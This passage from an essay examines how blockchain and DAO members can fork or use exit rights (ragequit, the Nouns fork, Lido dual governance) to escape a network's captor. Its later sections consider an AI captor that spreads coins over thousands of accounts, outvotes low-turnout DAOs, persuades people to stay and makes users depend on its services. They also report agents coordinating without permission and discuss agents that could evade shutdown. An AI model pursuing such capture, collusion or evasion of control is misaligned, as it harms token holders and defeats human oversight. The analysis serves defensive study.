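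The wave of failed loans that both services feared never came, and borrowers on Aave repaid quickly after the Merge. The lenders who had been stuck could then withdraw their ether, and had missed only the ETHW, worth about 3% as much. But when users fork to escape a captor, the fork's coins might be the ones that keep their value. A lender who couldn't withdraw before the split would then have the captor's coins and a doubtful claim to the fork's.

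Selling has a similar problem. Many automated exchanges, such as Uniswap, hold a pool of two assets and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant, so each sale of coins lowers their price. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 coins and 1 million dollars, and ten holders who want to leave each sell 100 coins, one after another. Ignoring fees, the first receives about 90,900 dollars and the last about 26,300.

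Stablecoins offer a way out only while people can move and redeem them. Aronoff and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls block production could censor redemptions, and that fear of this could start a run on every stablecoin on the network. Issuers keep much of their reserves in US government debt, which takes a day to turn into cash. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Circle was temporarily unable to move the $3.3 billion it had deposited there.

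A rush to leave could make capture cheaper. The staking service Lido gives customers a token called stETH for the ether they stake. At the time of the Merge, Lido controlled more than a quarter of all staked ether, and a fifth of all stETH was collateral for loans on Aave. If many of those loans had failed together, liquidators would have sold the collateral and pushed down its price. Heimbach and Schertenleib warn that somebody could then have bought staking power at a large discount.

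### Agreeing on software, a name and a date

Before people can move to a fork, developers have to produce software that works without the original team. In 2015, the Ethereum Foundation added a "difficulty bomb" to Ethereum's software that would gradually make mining too expensive to continue. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Legal Implications of the Ethereum Merge* (2022) lists it among the obstacles for EthereumPoW's supporters, along with recruiting miners and exchanges. Lee and colleagues use it as an example of a tactic in which someone makes the existing rules worse to get people to accept new ones. A captor who controls the main software could use the same tactic to stop people from staying on an older version.

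The two branches also need to mark their transactions so that nobody can replay a payment from one on the other. Kiffer and colleagues recount that the 2016 split between Ethereum and Ethereum Classic exposed this danger, after which developers adopted a standard network number, or chain ID, that ties a transaction to one branch. Forkast reports that when EthereumPoW launched, confusion over its chain ID left some people without their ETHW tokens, and scammers took advantage of the disorder. For about the first day, only a few miners produced blocks, and they earned unusually high rewards.

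Small groups may leave out replay protection. In August 2026, supporters of BIP 110, the limit on data in Bitcoin's blocks, planned to revive their stalled branch. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (Faridi, 2026) lists the lack of replay protection among the risks. Without it, someone who spent coins on that branch could also lose the corresponding bitcoin, which were worth far more.

People also have to take a position, and many never do. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they moved much of it through THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains. Its node operators split 19 to 18 over how to respond, and 53 of the 90 nodes had no recorded position. If a decision had required a majority of all nodes, the larger side would have needed 27 of the silent operators. Some may have been undecided or offline, and others may have preferred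 not to be on record in a case involving stolen money. In a fork, people who do nothing normally stay, because their computers keep running the old software.

Bitcoin's users found a way around this in 2017. Most of its developers supported SegWit, a soft fork that changed how blocks store signatures and made room for more payments. The software would activate SegWit once 95% of recent blocks signaled support, but for months miners fell far short. Some users then adopted a program, BIP 148, that from 1 August onward would reject every block that didn't signal support.

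If miners had ignored the deadline, those users would have ended up on a small branch. But SegWit was a soft fork, so ordinary nodes would have accepted its blocks as valid. If that branch had overtaken the other, every ordinary node would have switched to it, and miners on the other branch would have lost the rewards they had earned since the split. In late July, a few days before the deadline, miners themselves began rejecting blocks that didn't signal support for SegWit, and SegWit took effect in August.

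The users' threat probably wasn't the only reason miners activated SegWit. In May, companies and miners with most of the computing power had agreed to activate it together with larger blocks, and the plan for larger blocks became the failed SegWit2x proposal. The users' deadline still seems to have affected the timing, since miners acted just early enough to avoid a split.

This threat was unusually easy to make. The users kept their coins and the name bitcoin, and they didn't need an exchange to list anything unless the miners refused. The software fixed the date, so nobody had to wait for others to move first. People who did nothing would have followed the users' branch automatically if it had grown longer. The supporters of larger blocks had none of these advantages. They needed a hard fork, and when they left on 1 August they had to establish Bitcoin Cash as a separate coin with a new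 name.

Supporters of BIP 148 asked miners to accept a rule that most of them could tolerate. Miners who had captured the network for profit would have had more reason to resist. The same tactic failed for supporters of BIP 110 in 2026.

### Who stays behind, and what would help

These obstacles mostly hold back people with small holdings or little time. Such people are more likely to leave their coins at an exchange, learn about a split late and find the lending pool empty. Qureshi and Lee add that people who keep their keys offline for safety may not be able to act quickly. People who have staked their coins can have trouble too. Holders of stETH received no ETHW at the Merge, and in the months before it, stETH traded below ether by about the value of ETHW. The gap nearly closed afterwards, which suggests that traders had known stETH holders would not receive ETHW.

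Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Before any dispute begins, an exchange could state that it will credit both branches and keep withdrawals open until shortly before the split. A lending pool could divide its available coins among everyone who asks to leave within a certain period, instead of paying whoever comes first. In the example of 100 deposited ether, each lender would get 30% of their deposit back. Developers can include a chain ID in the first version of a fork's software and test it before the split.

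Stablecoin holders would benefit from redemption on more than one network. Circle (2022) paused deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum for about two hours before and after the Merge but planned to keep redeeming USDC through other blockchains. Redemption on other blockchains helps only people who already hold tokens there or can move them through a bridge in time.

A fork can't copy the dollars that back a stablecoin. The issuer could publish its criteria for choosing between branches, but it might not want to bind itself before knowing the facts, and Circle deliberately avoids doing so in its terms. People who want to leave without the issuer's approval need an economy that runs on the network's own coin, as Steem's users had.

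## Can the right to leave be written into the rules beforehand?

People who fork a network have to persuade developers, exchanges and stablecoin issuers to join them. Some DAOs avoid this by writing a right to leave into their rules from the start. Since a fork can't copy a DAO's treasury, these rules divide it. The DAO's program automatically pays departing members in coins that already have a price, and nobody else has to agree.

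### Ragequit

The simplest of these rights, called ragequit, became known through MolochDAO, a fund started in 2019 to support Ethereum projects. Its members own shares in a common treasury. A proposal that passes takes effect only after several days. During that time, members who did not vote for it can give up their shares. The program destroys the shares and pays those members the same fraction of the treasury, so the majority can spend only what is left.

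Suppose a treasury of 10,000 ether has 1,000 shares, each with a claim to 10 ether. An attacker buys 510 shares and passes a proposal to take everything. If the owners of the other 490 shares all leave in time, they receive 4,900 ether and the attacker gets 5,100. If the attacker paid 6 ether a share, or 3,060 in total, they make a profit of 2,040. This profit comes from the people who sold their shares for less than 10 ether each, since those who left got the full 10 ether per share.

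| Price the attacker paid per share | Profit with no exit right | Profit if all 490 leave | Profit if 200 of the 490 miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ether | 6,940 | 2,040 | 4,040 |
| 10 ether | 4,900 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 14 ether | 2,860 | −2,040 | −40 |

Ragequit therefore protects dissenters, but it does not alone deter a raid when shares trade below the value of their part of the treasury. The last column also shows how much inattention matters. If 200 shares stay behind by mistake, a raid is profitable at any price up to about 13.9 ether.

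If members can leave at any time, a large discount shouldn't last. A trader can buy one share for 6 ether, quit and collect 10, and such purchases push the price up until a raid no longer pays. But the exits also drain the treasury. *Heal Noun O'Clock*, a 2024 study of exit rules for a DAO named Nouns, finds that when members can leave at any moment, the treasury can't stay above a certain size, because beyond that point traders buy in just to cash out.

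Members without an exit right may have to defend a project's funds by threatening to destroy them. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attacks in November 2023 on Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned project whose contract still held various tokens. Other holders narrowly outvoted the first attacker. The second bought more tokens and was going to win, but members had already proposed moving the contract's tokens to where nobody could ever reach them, and that proposal would take effect a day before the attacker's. The attacker gave up in exchange for about $10,000. With ragequit, the members could have withdrawn their shares instead.

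### The Nouns fork

Nouns DAO auctions one picture a day as an NFT, a unique token on the blockchain. Each token, called a Noun, carries one vote, and the winning bids go into a shared treasury. In August 2023, the DAO adopted an exit right for groups. Nouns DAO's *Introducing Nouns Fork* (2023) explains that the developers rejected plain ragequit because they wanted departures to be rare and to involve many members, which they hoped would prevent financial abuse.

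Members who want to leave place their Nouns in escrow, a contract that holds them temporarily. They can take the Nouns back until the fork begins, but can't vote with them in the meantime. Once the escrow holds 20% of all Nouns, anyone can start the fork, which creates a new DAO that other members can join for about a week. The old DAO can't carry out proposals during that week, so a captor can't empty the treasury while people are leaving. The new DAO receives its proportional share of the ether and other ordinary tokens, and its members get replacement Nouns with the same numbers and pictures.

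An attacker can join the fork too, because the contract doesn't record which Nouns were used to vote for each proposal. The developers knew this and gave every member of the new DAO an individual right to ragequit. They also worried that if 140 Nouns left together, the holders of 130 could gang up on the holders of the other 10, who would have too few to fork again.

Members used the rule within weeks, although nobody had captured Nouns. The escrow passed 20% by 8 September. According to ChainCatcher's *All DAO organizations are either forking or on the path to forking*, 472 of the 846 Nouns (56%) eventually left, taking nearly $27.3 million. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that the new treasury then fell from 16,750 to 7,700 ether as members ragequit, collecting 35.5 ether per Noun. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again* reports that less than 1,000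 ether remained by the time a second fork was under way, and that those who had left showed little interest in building a new Nouns.

Some holders who joined the Nouns fork complained about how the DAO was run. The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To 'Rage Quit' Through New Fork* reports that many cited proposals to spend millions of dollars on a single NFT from another collection. One member said the most engaged people were leaving because the DAO lacked direction. Others wanted a quick profit. Nouns had sold for less than 30 ether in mid-August, so a buyer at 30 who received 35.5 a month later earned 18%. CoinDesk (2023) names a well-known trader who owned 28 Nouns. It is hard to tell how many people had each motive, because critics and traders joined the same fork and could collect the same payment.

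By July 2024 there had been three forks, and the treasury had fallen to 40% of its $50 million peak. *Heal Noun O'Clock* attributes a large part of the outflow to traders. They could still profit despite the 20% threshold, but they had to wait for other traders, and perhaps unhappy members, to join them before they could collect.

The study compares several remedies. One is a tax on leaving, which makes it less attractive to buy Nouns for the payout. But a tax that stays in the old treasury also rewards a raider. In the example of 1,000 shares, a 10% tax would leave the 490 dissenters with 4,410 ether and raise the attacker's profit from 2,040 to 2,530. Another remedy limits each payout to the Noun's original auction price. This removes the traders' profit entirely, according to the study, but is difficult to build. It would also not stop a majority holder from taking the remaining money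 by vote.

### Paying in slowly

Nouns later planned to replace the fork because it wanted to become a type of nonprofit association under Wyoming law, which restricts payments to members. *From Forks to Streams* outlines the replacement, and *Updated spec for stream based minority protection* (2024) gives the details. A buyer who wins an auction for 10 ether pays 2 immediately. The other 8 go into a separate contract that passes them to the DAO over 1,500 days. After 375 days, the buyer can return the Noun and get back the 6 ether that the DAO hasn't yet received.

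This protects latecomers much better than ragequit does, because no vote can move the money in the separate contract. A member who notices a capture a week late loses only about 0.04 ether. But the protection shrinks every day and ends after about four years. Owners of Nouns sold before the change would get no refund, and once members switched off the fork, nobody would have the right to leave with a share of the existing treasury.

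Nouns took its new legal form on 17 March 2025, as Satori and card (2025) report in *Introducing Nouns DUNA*. It is unclear whether members had disabled the fork by then. In May, the DAO wrote to Wyoming legislators that the transition had not changed its contracts or governance procedures (*Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association*, 2025).

### Waiting periods

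Ragequit and the Nouns fork both depend on a pause between a decision and its effect. In April 2022, an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to get two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, then used an emergency function to carry out their own proposal without that pause. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Even a short delay would have stopped this attack, because a flash loan lasts for only one transaction.

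DAOs can add waiting time before, during or after a vote. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, 11 wait one to seven days before voting starts, while eight start immediately or almost immediately. Three extend the vote by two days if it reaches the required turnout late, which makes a last-minute surprise like the one at Compound less useful. The staking service Lido has a final voting phase in which it accepts only votes against a proposal, and its members lengthened that phase from one day to two, according to *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026*.

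A delay after the vote is useful only if somebody can act during it. At ENS, which runs a naming system on Ethereum, any four members of an eight-person council can cancel a proposal during the delay, but they can't use their emergency power for anything else. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* records a 2026 vote to keep the council for another two years. As long as the council monitors proposals, its power to cancel them protects people who don't follow them.

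If members must leave to protect themselves, the delay before a proposal takes effect must be long enough for them to notice it and withdraw their money. Ragequit takes one transaction, so a few days may be enough. Withdrawing staked ether can take much longer because the queue of departing validators grows when many want to leave at once. A fixed delay would therefore be either too short in a crisis or longer than necessary at other times.

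### Lido's dual governance

Lido's solution is a delay that grows as more people object. Holders of its LDO token vote on changes to the programs that handle customers' ether. The customers hold a separate token, stETH, which doesn't let them control the service. When Lido adopted dual governance in June 2025, it still managed over a quarter of all staked ether, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*. The final vote was nearly unanimous, but the votes in favor came to only 5.35% of all LDO.

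Under dual governance, stETH holders can place their stETH in escrow to object to a proposal that LDO holders have approved. Lido DAO's *LIP-28* sets the thresholds, and Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* explains what happens at each.

| Share of all stETH in escrow | What happens to the proposal | What happens to the stETH in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | It can take effect after three days, plus a one-day technical buffer | Owners can take it back after five hours |
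| 1% to 10% | It waits between 5 and 45 days, depending on the amount in escrow | Owners can take it back after five hours |
| 10% or more | It stays blocked until everyone in the escrow has left Lido | Lido converts it to ether, which then stays locked for 60 to 180 days |

Holders with between 1% and 10% can only delay a proposal, which gives them time to withdraw or persuade LDO holders to cancel it. At 10%, the delay turns into a "rage quit" when the objection period ends. The withdrawn ether goes into a contract that LDO holders don't control, so they can't change the rules for people who are already leaving.

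The long lock is meant to stop large stakers from using rage quits to bully LDO holders. But it also gives each staker a reason to let others object, because someone who makes an ordinary withdrawal avoids the lock and still benefits from the delay the escrow creates. If too many people do this, the escrow never reaches 10%. Stakers who wait do take some risk, since once a rage quit has begun, new requests for ordinary withdrawals go to the back of the queue.

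When a proposal is hostile, Lido advises people to request an ordinary withdrawal first and then put the receipt in escrow. They keep their place in the queue, and the receipt counts toward both thresholds. But if a rage quit follows, the lock applies to them as well.

Stakers don't seem to have used any of this yet. Lido's forum thread on the mechanism, *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, runs to mid-2026 and mentions neither an extended delay nor a rage quit. The mechanism may have discouraged hostile proposals, or nobody may have planned one. Either way, only audits and simulations show how it might behave in a real crisis. A participant in an earlier discussion, *LDO+stETH dual governance*, warned that a mass exit would create a long queue of departing validators and reduce the stake that secures Ethereum.

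### Who and what the exit leaves out

An exit right covers only what its contract can pay out. When Nouns members fork, any NFTs in the treasury stay with the old DAO because the program can't divide them. A Lido contributor confirmed in the forum thread that spending from the DAO's own treasury doesn't pass through dual governance. Someone who captured the LDO vote could therefore spend that treasury without giving stakers a chance to object.

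Many people also keep their tokens where the exit contract can't count them. Exchange customers must move their stETH to their own wallet before they can object. Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* reports that people who have put stETH into certain other investment programs must withdraw it first. If fewer than 1% of tokens reach the escrow in the first few days, the proposal takes effect, however many people would have objected with more time.

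All these rights also depend on the underlying blockchain working normally, because ragequitting, joining a fork and placing stETH in escrow are all transactions on Ethereum. A majority of Ethereum's validators could leave these transactions out of blocks until the deadline passed. The DAO's program would then treat the blocked members as if they had chosen to stay.

A captor may be able to change the exit rule itself. The DAO can disable the Nouns fork just by passing a proposal that raises the threshold from 20% to 100%. Opponents with at least 20% of the Nouns can start a fork before the change takes effect, if they realize what the proposal would do. A smaller minority has no way to take its share out of the original DAO, even before the change.

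### When the delay protects an attacker

A rule that slows down someone who has captured governance also slows down repairs. A vote at Lido takes five days, and the standard delay brings the total to eight or nine. The attacker on Cronos needed less than two hours to move $9 million off the network. If someone discovered a similar flaw in Lido's programs, stakers would want it fixed much sooner than dual governance would allow. Anyone willing to tie up 1% of all stETH could delay the repair further.

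Lido deals with this by letting small committees act faster. Three members of a six-person committee can pause important contracts, including withdrawals, for 11 days, which is enough time for a vote and the standard delay but not for an extended delay. If stakers are objecting at the time, five of the six can extend the pause until the DAO votes to lift it.

This creates a deadlock during a rage quit, because no vote can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn, and they can't withdraw until a vote lifts the pause. Lido therefore set up a third body, the Tiebreaker Committee, made up of software builders, companies that run validators and members of the wider Ethereum community. Any two of the three groups can together restart withdrawals. They can also carry out the blocked proposal, so stakers have to trust them not to side with a captor.

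Another committee can switch off dual governance and return full control to LDO voters. This power was due to expire on 20 June 2026. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027, partly because AI tools were helping researchers find more flaws in programs that had already passed audits. According to *What the vote is about*, a guide to the vote, the proposal had to go through dual governance, which gave stakers a chance to delay it or leave. They would have no such chance if the committee used its power. Five of its seven members must agree to use it, and three come from Lido's own teams, so at least two of the four outsiders would have to agree.

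## What changes when the captor is an AI system?

The exit rights in Nouns' and Lido's rules protect people who notice a hostile decision and react before a deadline. An AI system seeking control of a network could make noticing and reacting harder by spreading its coins over thousands of accounts, voting on every proposal and arguing with every opponent at once. Nobody has shown that an AI system carried out any of the captures or attacks described so far. The proposal that let an attacker drain two applications on Neutron was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but anyone can choose a title, and Qubic disrupted Monero by paying miners. The evidence so far covers separate abilities that an AI captor would need, and any account of how it would combine them rests on argument.

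### What AI agents do in governance now

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. In a DAO, it might advise voters, vote or control funds. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such agents among 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains and have a traded token. Their latest data run to 1 September 2026. Of the 750 projects with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, 44 of them in a sentence that also mentioned an agent. Most of the 44 gave token holders a vote or described rules for controlling agents. Only 10 described agents that take part in governance themselves. One of these is Internet Computer, a large general-purpose blockchain. The other nine were worth $50 million together, about 0.3% of the value of all 855 projects.

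Some AI agents have voted with real tokens. In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO lent the votes of 7 million tokens from its treasury to Event Horizon, a company that wanted to give more people a say. Event Horizon's *The mission* explains that the company turned to AI because its users cared about governance but had no time to read forums and proposals. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the company deployed more than 200 voting agents, which handled over $204 million in votes. Almost all of this voting power was on loan, so the agents had very little of their own to lose.

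The same essay describes a rapid collapse of such projects between September 2025 and March 2026. The companies that closed included x23.ai, which had summarized proposals and tracked voters for 29 DAOs, and Tally, a voting platform that served more than 500 organizations.

Other agents exist mainly in plans. The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, scheduled one agent for early 2026 to vote on people's behalf and another for the following quarter to coordinate decisions, according to its *AI Governance Product Roadmap*. House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* describes the network's AI delegates as still in development. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) review five research systems for AI in governance and find that no working DAO has used any of them with real stakes.

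Agents also make payments, though very small ones. Shen and colleagues counted 432,913 payments totaling $130,171 through one system designed for agents on the Base network. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. Most agents use an ordinary key or their operator's wallet, so the blockchain alone doesn't show whether a person or a program made a payment.

### Does agreeing with the majority show good judgment?

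The largest test of an AI voter used past decisions, and none of the AI's votes counted. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) took 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. For each one, their system collected the text, the forum discussion, the votes so far, similar earlier proposals and market data. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, then chose the option it rated best for the organization's long-term growth and generated an explanation.

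The model chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had voted at least five times. It still matched 91.7% of results when it was given neither the votes nor the discussion, so it wasn't simply copying the running tally. But its success depended heavily on the kind of proposal.

| Kind of proposal | Number | Human voters who matched the result | AI choices that matched the result |
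|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Yes or no, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Three-quarters of the proposals were yes-or-no votes on a change, and their results were easy to guess. Across all proposals, the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option received 60% or less, the model matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

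One-sided results are common in DAOs. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026) studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs vote. They found that the option the proposal's author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Where they could separate out the author's own tokens, those tokens explained about a third of the advantage. An agent could therefore match most results by voting the same way as the proposal's author.

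This makes agreement a poor safeguard against capture. In a captured DAO the captor's option wins, so an agent that matched every result would always side with the captor. An agent could also vote with the majority on 999 routine proposals and then help to empty the treasury on the thousandth. If that proposal passed, the agent's record of agreement would still be perfect. AI models have improved since gpt-4o-mini, and a current one would probably handle close votes better, but researchers would still need a test other than agreement with vote results. Xia and colleagues found no study that measured how AI voters compare with human ones when somebody is trying to manipulate the vote.

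### A voter that always turns up

Most eligible voters in DAOs don't vote. Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, found that DAOs have lower participation and more concentrated voting power than ordinary companies. Xia and colleagues report that the study's average turnout was 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters control 76.2% of the voting power.

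Low turnout favors an AI because it can keep voting without getting tired. Suppose a DAO has 1 million tokens and people usually cast 50,000 of them, the share that Falk and colleagues found to be typical. An AI with 50,001 tokens would win even if every regular voter opposed it, unless others turned up. A person with that many tokens could also win any single vote, but would have to follow every proposal for months to control the DAO. An AI could do that with little effort, and could resubmit a rejected proposal with small changes until opponents stopped paying attention. Compound's attackers won on their third attempt, after opposition had dwindled.

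Where voting power is concentrated, a few large voters could defeat the AI if somebody alerted them in time, but the AI would also have only a few people to win over.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports that in February 2026 Buterin responded to low turnout by proposing personal AI "stewards" that learn from a user's past actions and vote on the user's behalf. BeTrueCore, which is promoting its own voting system, would rather have people vote themselves with cryptographic protection. In the example, if stewards voted 60% of everyone else's tokens against the AI, the number of tokens it needed would rise from about 50,000 to 375,000.

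However, stewards that rely on the same model may make the same mistakes, and whoever controls the model could influence them all. Xia and colleagues warn that votes might then reflect the preferences of a few model operators. They also cite experiments in which people handed their votes to others two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups made worse decisions than if everyone had voted.

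### Could a fork find the captor's coins?

Hive's developers could exclude the coins Sun had bought from the fork because they sat in a few known accounts. An AI captor could divide its coins among thousands of accounts and give each one a different history of trades, votes and forum posts. People can do this too, but running so many convincing identities takes them a lot of work.

Creating identities for agents is already easy. A public register for AI agents opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other networks. By September it had 530,266 entries from 321,100 addresses. Shen and colleagues found that on BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered an average of about 1.2 agents each, possibly because people were creating disposable addresses in the hope of free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on entries per address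 would stop the pattern on Avalanche but not the one on BNB Chain. The register also collects feedback on agents' reliability, but a single address had written all the feedback on one network.

In a hypothetical DAO, a captor holds 30% of the tokens, divided equally among 10,000 accounts, and 90,000 other accounts hold the rest, also in equal amounts. The developers of a fork use a program to flag suspicious accounts, and they cancel the tokens of every flagged account. A stricter setting finds more of the captor's accounts but also flags more innocent ones.

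| Setting | Captor's accounts found | Innocent accounts canceled | Captor's share of the fork's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 900 | 17.8% |
| Medium | 90% | 4,500 | 4.3% |
| Strict | 99% | 18,000 | 0.5% |

Even under the medium setting, the captor keeps almost as many tokens as voters usually cast, so it could soon threaten the fork too. The strict setting nearly removes the captor but takes the tokens of one in five innocent accounts. Those owners would have good reason to oppose the fork, and the captor could encourage them.

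Detection may be easier than this. Transfers between accounts leave public traces, and investigators linked 29 wallets to the attack on Compound. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes AI programs that find fake voters by analyzing the network of accounts. But Xia and colleagues point out that a DAO couldn't enforce a limit on AI votes without a reliable way to tell AI voters from people, and no existing standard provides one.

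The captor might be several AI systems with different owners. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that many AI agents had coordinated with one another without permission. If agents with different owners captured a network together, a fork that canceled their tokens would take some from people who hadn't known what their agents were doing.

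### Can an AI outrun the people trying to leave?

Ordinary programs already act as fast as a blockchain allows. Beanstalk's attacker needed only one transaction, which left people no time to intervene. AI mainly speeds up work that used to take experts days or weeks, such as finding a flaw and writing the program to exploit it. Xia and colleagues describe EVMbench, a test based on 120 flaws from real code audits, in which leading AI agents found and exploited flaws from start to finish. An agent could also respond immediately to each countermeasure, for example by switching to another bridge if validators closed the first.

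If a proposal can't take effect for three days, an AI captor has to wait as long as a human would, however intelligent it is. Defenders can use AI too, so the waiting period may help them more than it did before. It must still be long enough for the slowest people to hear about the proposal, understand it and perhaps withdraw their tokens from an exchange.

Remedies that take weeks are riskier when the captor is an AI system, because it could spend all of that time trying to persuade the people who left to come back. On Ethereum, for example, a minority that forked away from a validator with 60% of the stake would need almost four weeks before its branch could finalize blocks.

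### Persuading people to stay

An AI captor might succeed, since experiments have found that AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled people. Its advantage may be smaller among people who have their own money at stake and hear from organized opponents.

A captor can also keep people from leaving without changing their opinion of it, by convincing them that fewer others will leave. In the earlier model of leaving as a game, with a network worth 100 to each member, a switching cost of 20 and a levy of 30, people should leave if they expect more than 45% of the others to go. If they expect 55%, the captor only has to lower that expectation by 10 points, which it could do by filling the forum with accounts that claim to be staying.

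People can protect themselves by relying on those they know. Steem's users followed a well-known member when they tried to vote Sun out, and developers and exchange staff can call one another. An ordinary holder who knows the community only through a forum has no such contacts and may not be able to tell which posts are genuine.

### When the captor runs the services

A network may also come to depend on the AI that captures it. Suppose an AI system checks the network's code, answers users' questions and supplies the prices that lending programs need. A fork copies the contracts that use these services, but the AI's operator, or the AI itself, decides whether to serve the new branch. Users of the new branch are then in the same position as USDC holders, who need Circle to recognize their branch.

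In the game, this dependence raises the cost of switching. If the levy is 60 and replacing the AI's services raises the switching cost from 20 to 80, people should leave only if they expect more than 60% of the others to follow, up from 30%. A captor that provided good, cheap services for years could make leaving very expensive before it did anything people objected to.

Copying the ledger wouldn't copy the AI model behind the services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that a smart contract can't practically run a large model, because every computer in the network would have to repeat the calculation. The model runs elsewhere, and the contract receives only its results. A community can reduce its dependence on one supplier by using models that anyone may download and by testing a second supplier before it needs one.

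### Could holders refuse to sell?

An AI needs coins or votes to capture a proof-of-stake network, however persuasive or fast it is. Unless it can forge signatures, it has to get those coins or votes from people who may refuse. If the people who keep their coins stake enough of them, no amount of money can buy control.

If Ethereum's existing stakers never sold, an outsider could still reach half of the stake by buying and staking 43.8 million of the roughly 78 million unstaked ether. Holders of about 17 million of those coins could prevent this by staking them and refusing to sell, since honest stakers would then have more than half of all ether. Honest stakers would need two thirds of all ether, about 81 million, to stop an outsider from getting a third of the stake and blocking finality.

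The difficulty is keeping holders from selling. Each holder would do best by selling at a high price while the others refused, and if many reasoned this way, the AI would get the coins it wanted. An AI could also borrow coins or persuade holders to delegate their votes. Much of the stake belongs to customers of exchanges and other companies, so a few managers could hand it over. In a DAO, holders who refuse to sell must also vote, because unused votes don't block a proposal. Staked ether is safer in this respect because validators' software votes automatically.

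### AI help for people who leave

AI can also make it cheaper to watch for a capture. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* mentions programs that compare what a proposal's code would do with its author's description. Shen and colleagues describe an auditing tool that checks 1,000 lines of a smart contract in about 14 seconds, for roughly one cent per scan. It found nine flaws that human auditors had missed. A personal agent could read every proposal and contact its user only when something threatened their money.

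So far, few projects seem to provide this protection. Shen and colleagues found none that reported using agents to check whether a DAO carries out its decisions as voted. x23.ai closed because it wanted "healthier unit economics", which suggests DAOs may not pay enough for such help until after an attack.

AI could also make the move easier. An agent could help write and test a fork's software, guide users through withdrawals and claim their coins on the new branch. If this lowered the cost of switching from 20 to 5, a member facing a levy of 10 would leave if they expected at least 47.5% of the others to go, instead of 55%. Agents could also make conditional promises, such as "My user will leave if 40% of the others do." A program could collect these promises and carry them out only once enough people had joined, so that nobody risked leaving alone.

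Nobody has measured how much these tools would help in a real capture. Exchanges would still decide which coins to list, and Circle would still have only one set of dollars, so it could back its tokens on only one side of a fork. The agents would also have to be independent of the captor, because someone who relied on the captor's own AI to warn them and plan their exit would be no safer than before.

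### When a fork removes safeguards

Some decentralized networks develop and run AI models. On Bittensor, for example, participants earn rewards for helping to train models, and token votes help decide how to distribute those rewards. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded the AI marketplace SingularityNET, has raised the concern that a decentralized AI network should be hard to fork.

That would make sense if the network's rules were what kept its AI safe. Members might vote to require developers to train models according to agreed safety principles, with anyone who can't prove they did so losing a deposit. Allen and colleagues discuss such a penalty, although methods for proving how someone trained a model aren't yet practical for the most advanced models. Developers who found the rule too expensive could copy the ledger and any published models, delete the rule and attract users with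 lower prices.

A fork that removes limits on a dangerous AI uses the same steps as an escape from a captor, and the software can't distinguish between them. One practical test is who bears the consequences. Hive's users mostly risked their own coins and reputations, whereas removing an AI's limits can harm people who never joined either network and had no vote on the change.

But if an AI system had captured Bittensor's votes, the barriers that make the network hard to fork would also protect the AI by making it hard for everyone else to leave. Allen and colleagues also see a benefit in variety, since different communities could govern their own versions of a model.

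A possible compromise is to let departing members take their share of the treasury, as ragequit allows, but not the model. This works only while the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, remain private. But whoever holds the weights has a great deal of power over the network, and members who leave have to find or train another model.

### What stays outside the ledger

A fork can make an AI captor's coins worthless on the new branch, but the AI runs on computers that the fork doesn't affect. It keeps any money it has moved to other networks and any private information it has gathered. If somebody has published its weights, others can keep running it whatever the community decides. Similarly, Allen and colleagues write that a vote about AI can change a smart contract directly, but whoever runs a model elsewhere may ignore the result.

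They also warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could create autonomous agents that nobody can stop. An agent that paid for its own servers with coins on several networks would lose only one source of income if the users of one network forked it. The tiny payments on Base suggest that few agents can support themselves yet, though those figures cover only one payment route on one network. To stop such an agent, people would need its hosting companies to shut down its servers, perhaps under a court order.

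## Could a fork save a network whose signatures an AI can forge?

An AI system that could forge digital signatures could spend and vote with other people's coins, and every node would accept the result. It wouldn't have to buy coins, rent votes or persuade holders to sell. This is the hardest case for a fork. Hive could leave out Sun's coins because the ledger showed which accounts held them, but a forger acts through the victims' own accounts. A fork that copies everyone's balances would have the same problem, because the forger can use the same keys on the new branch.

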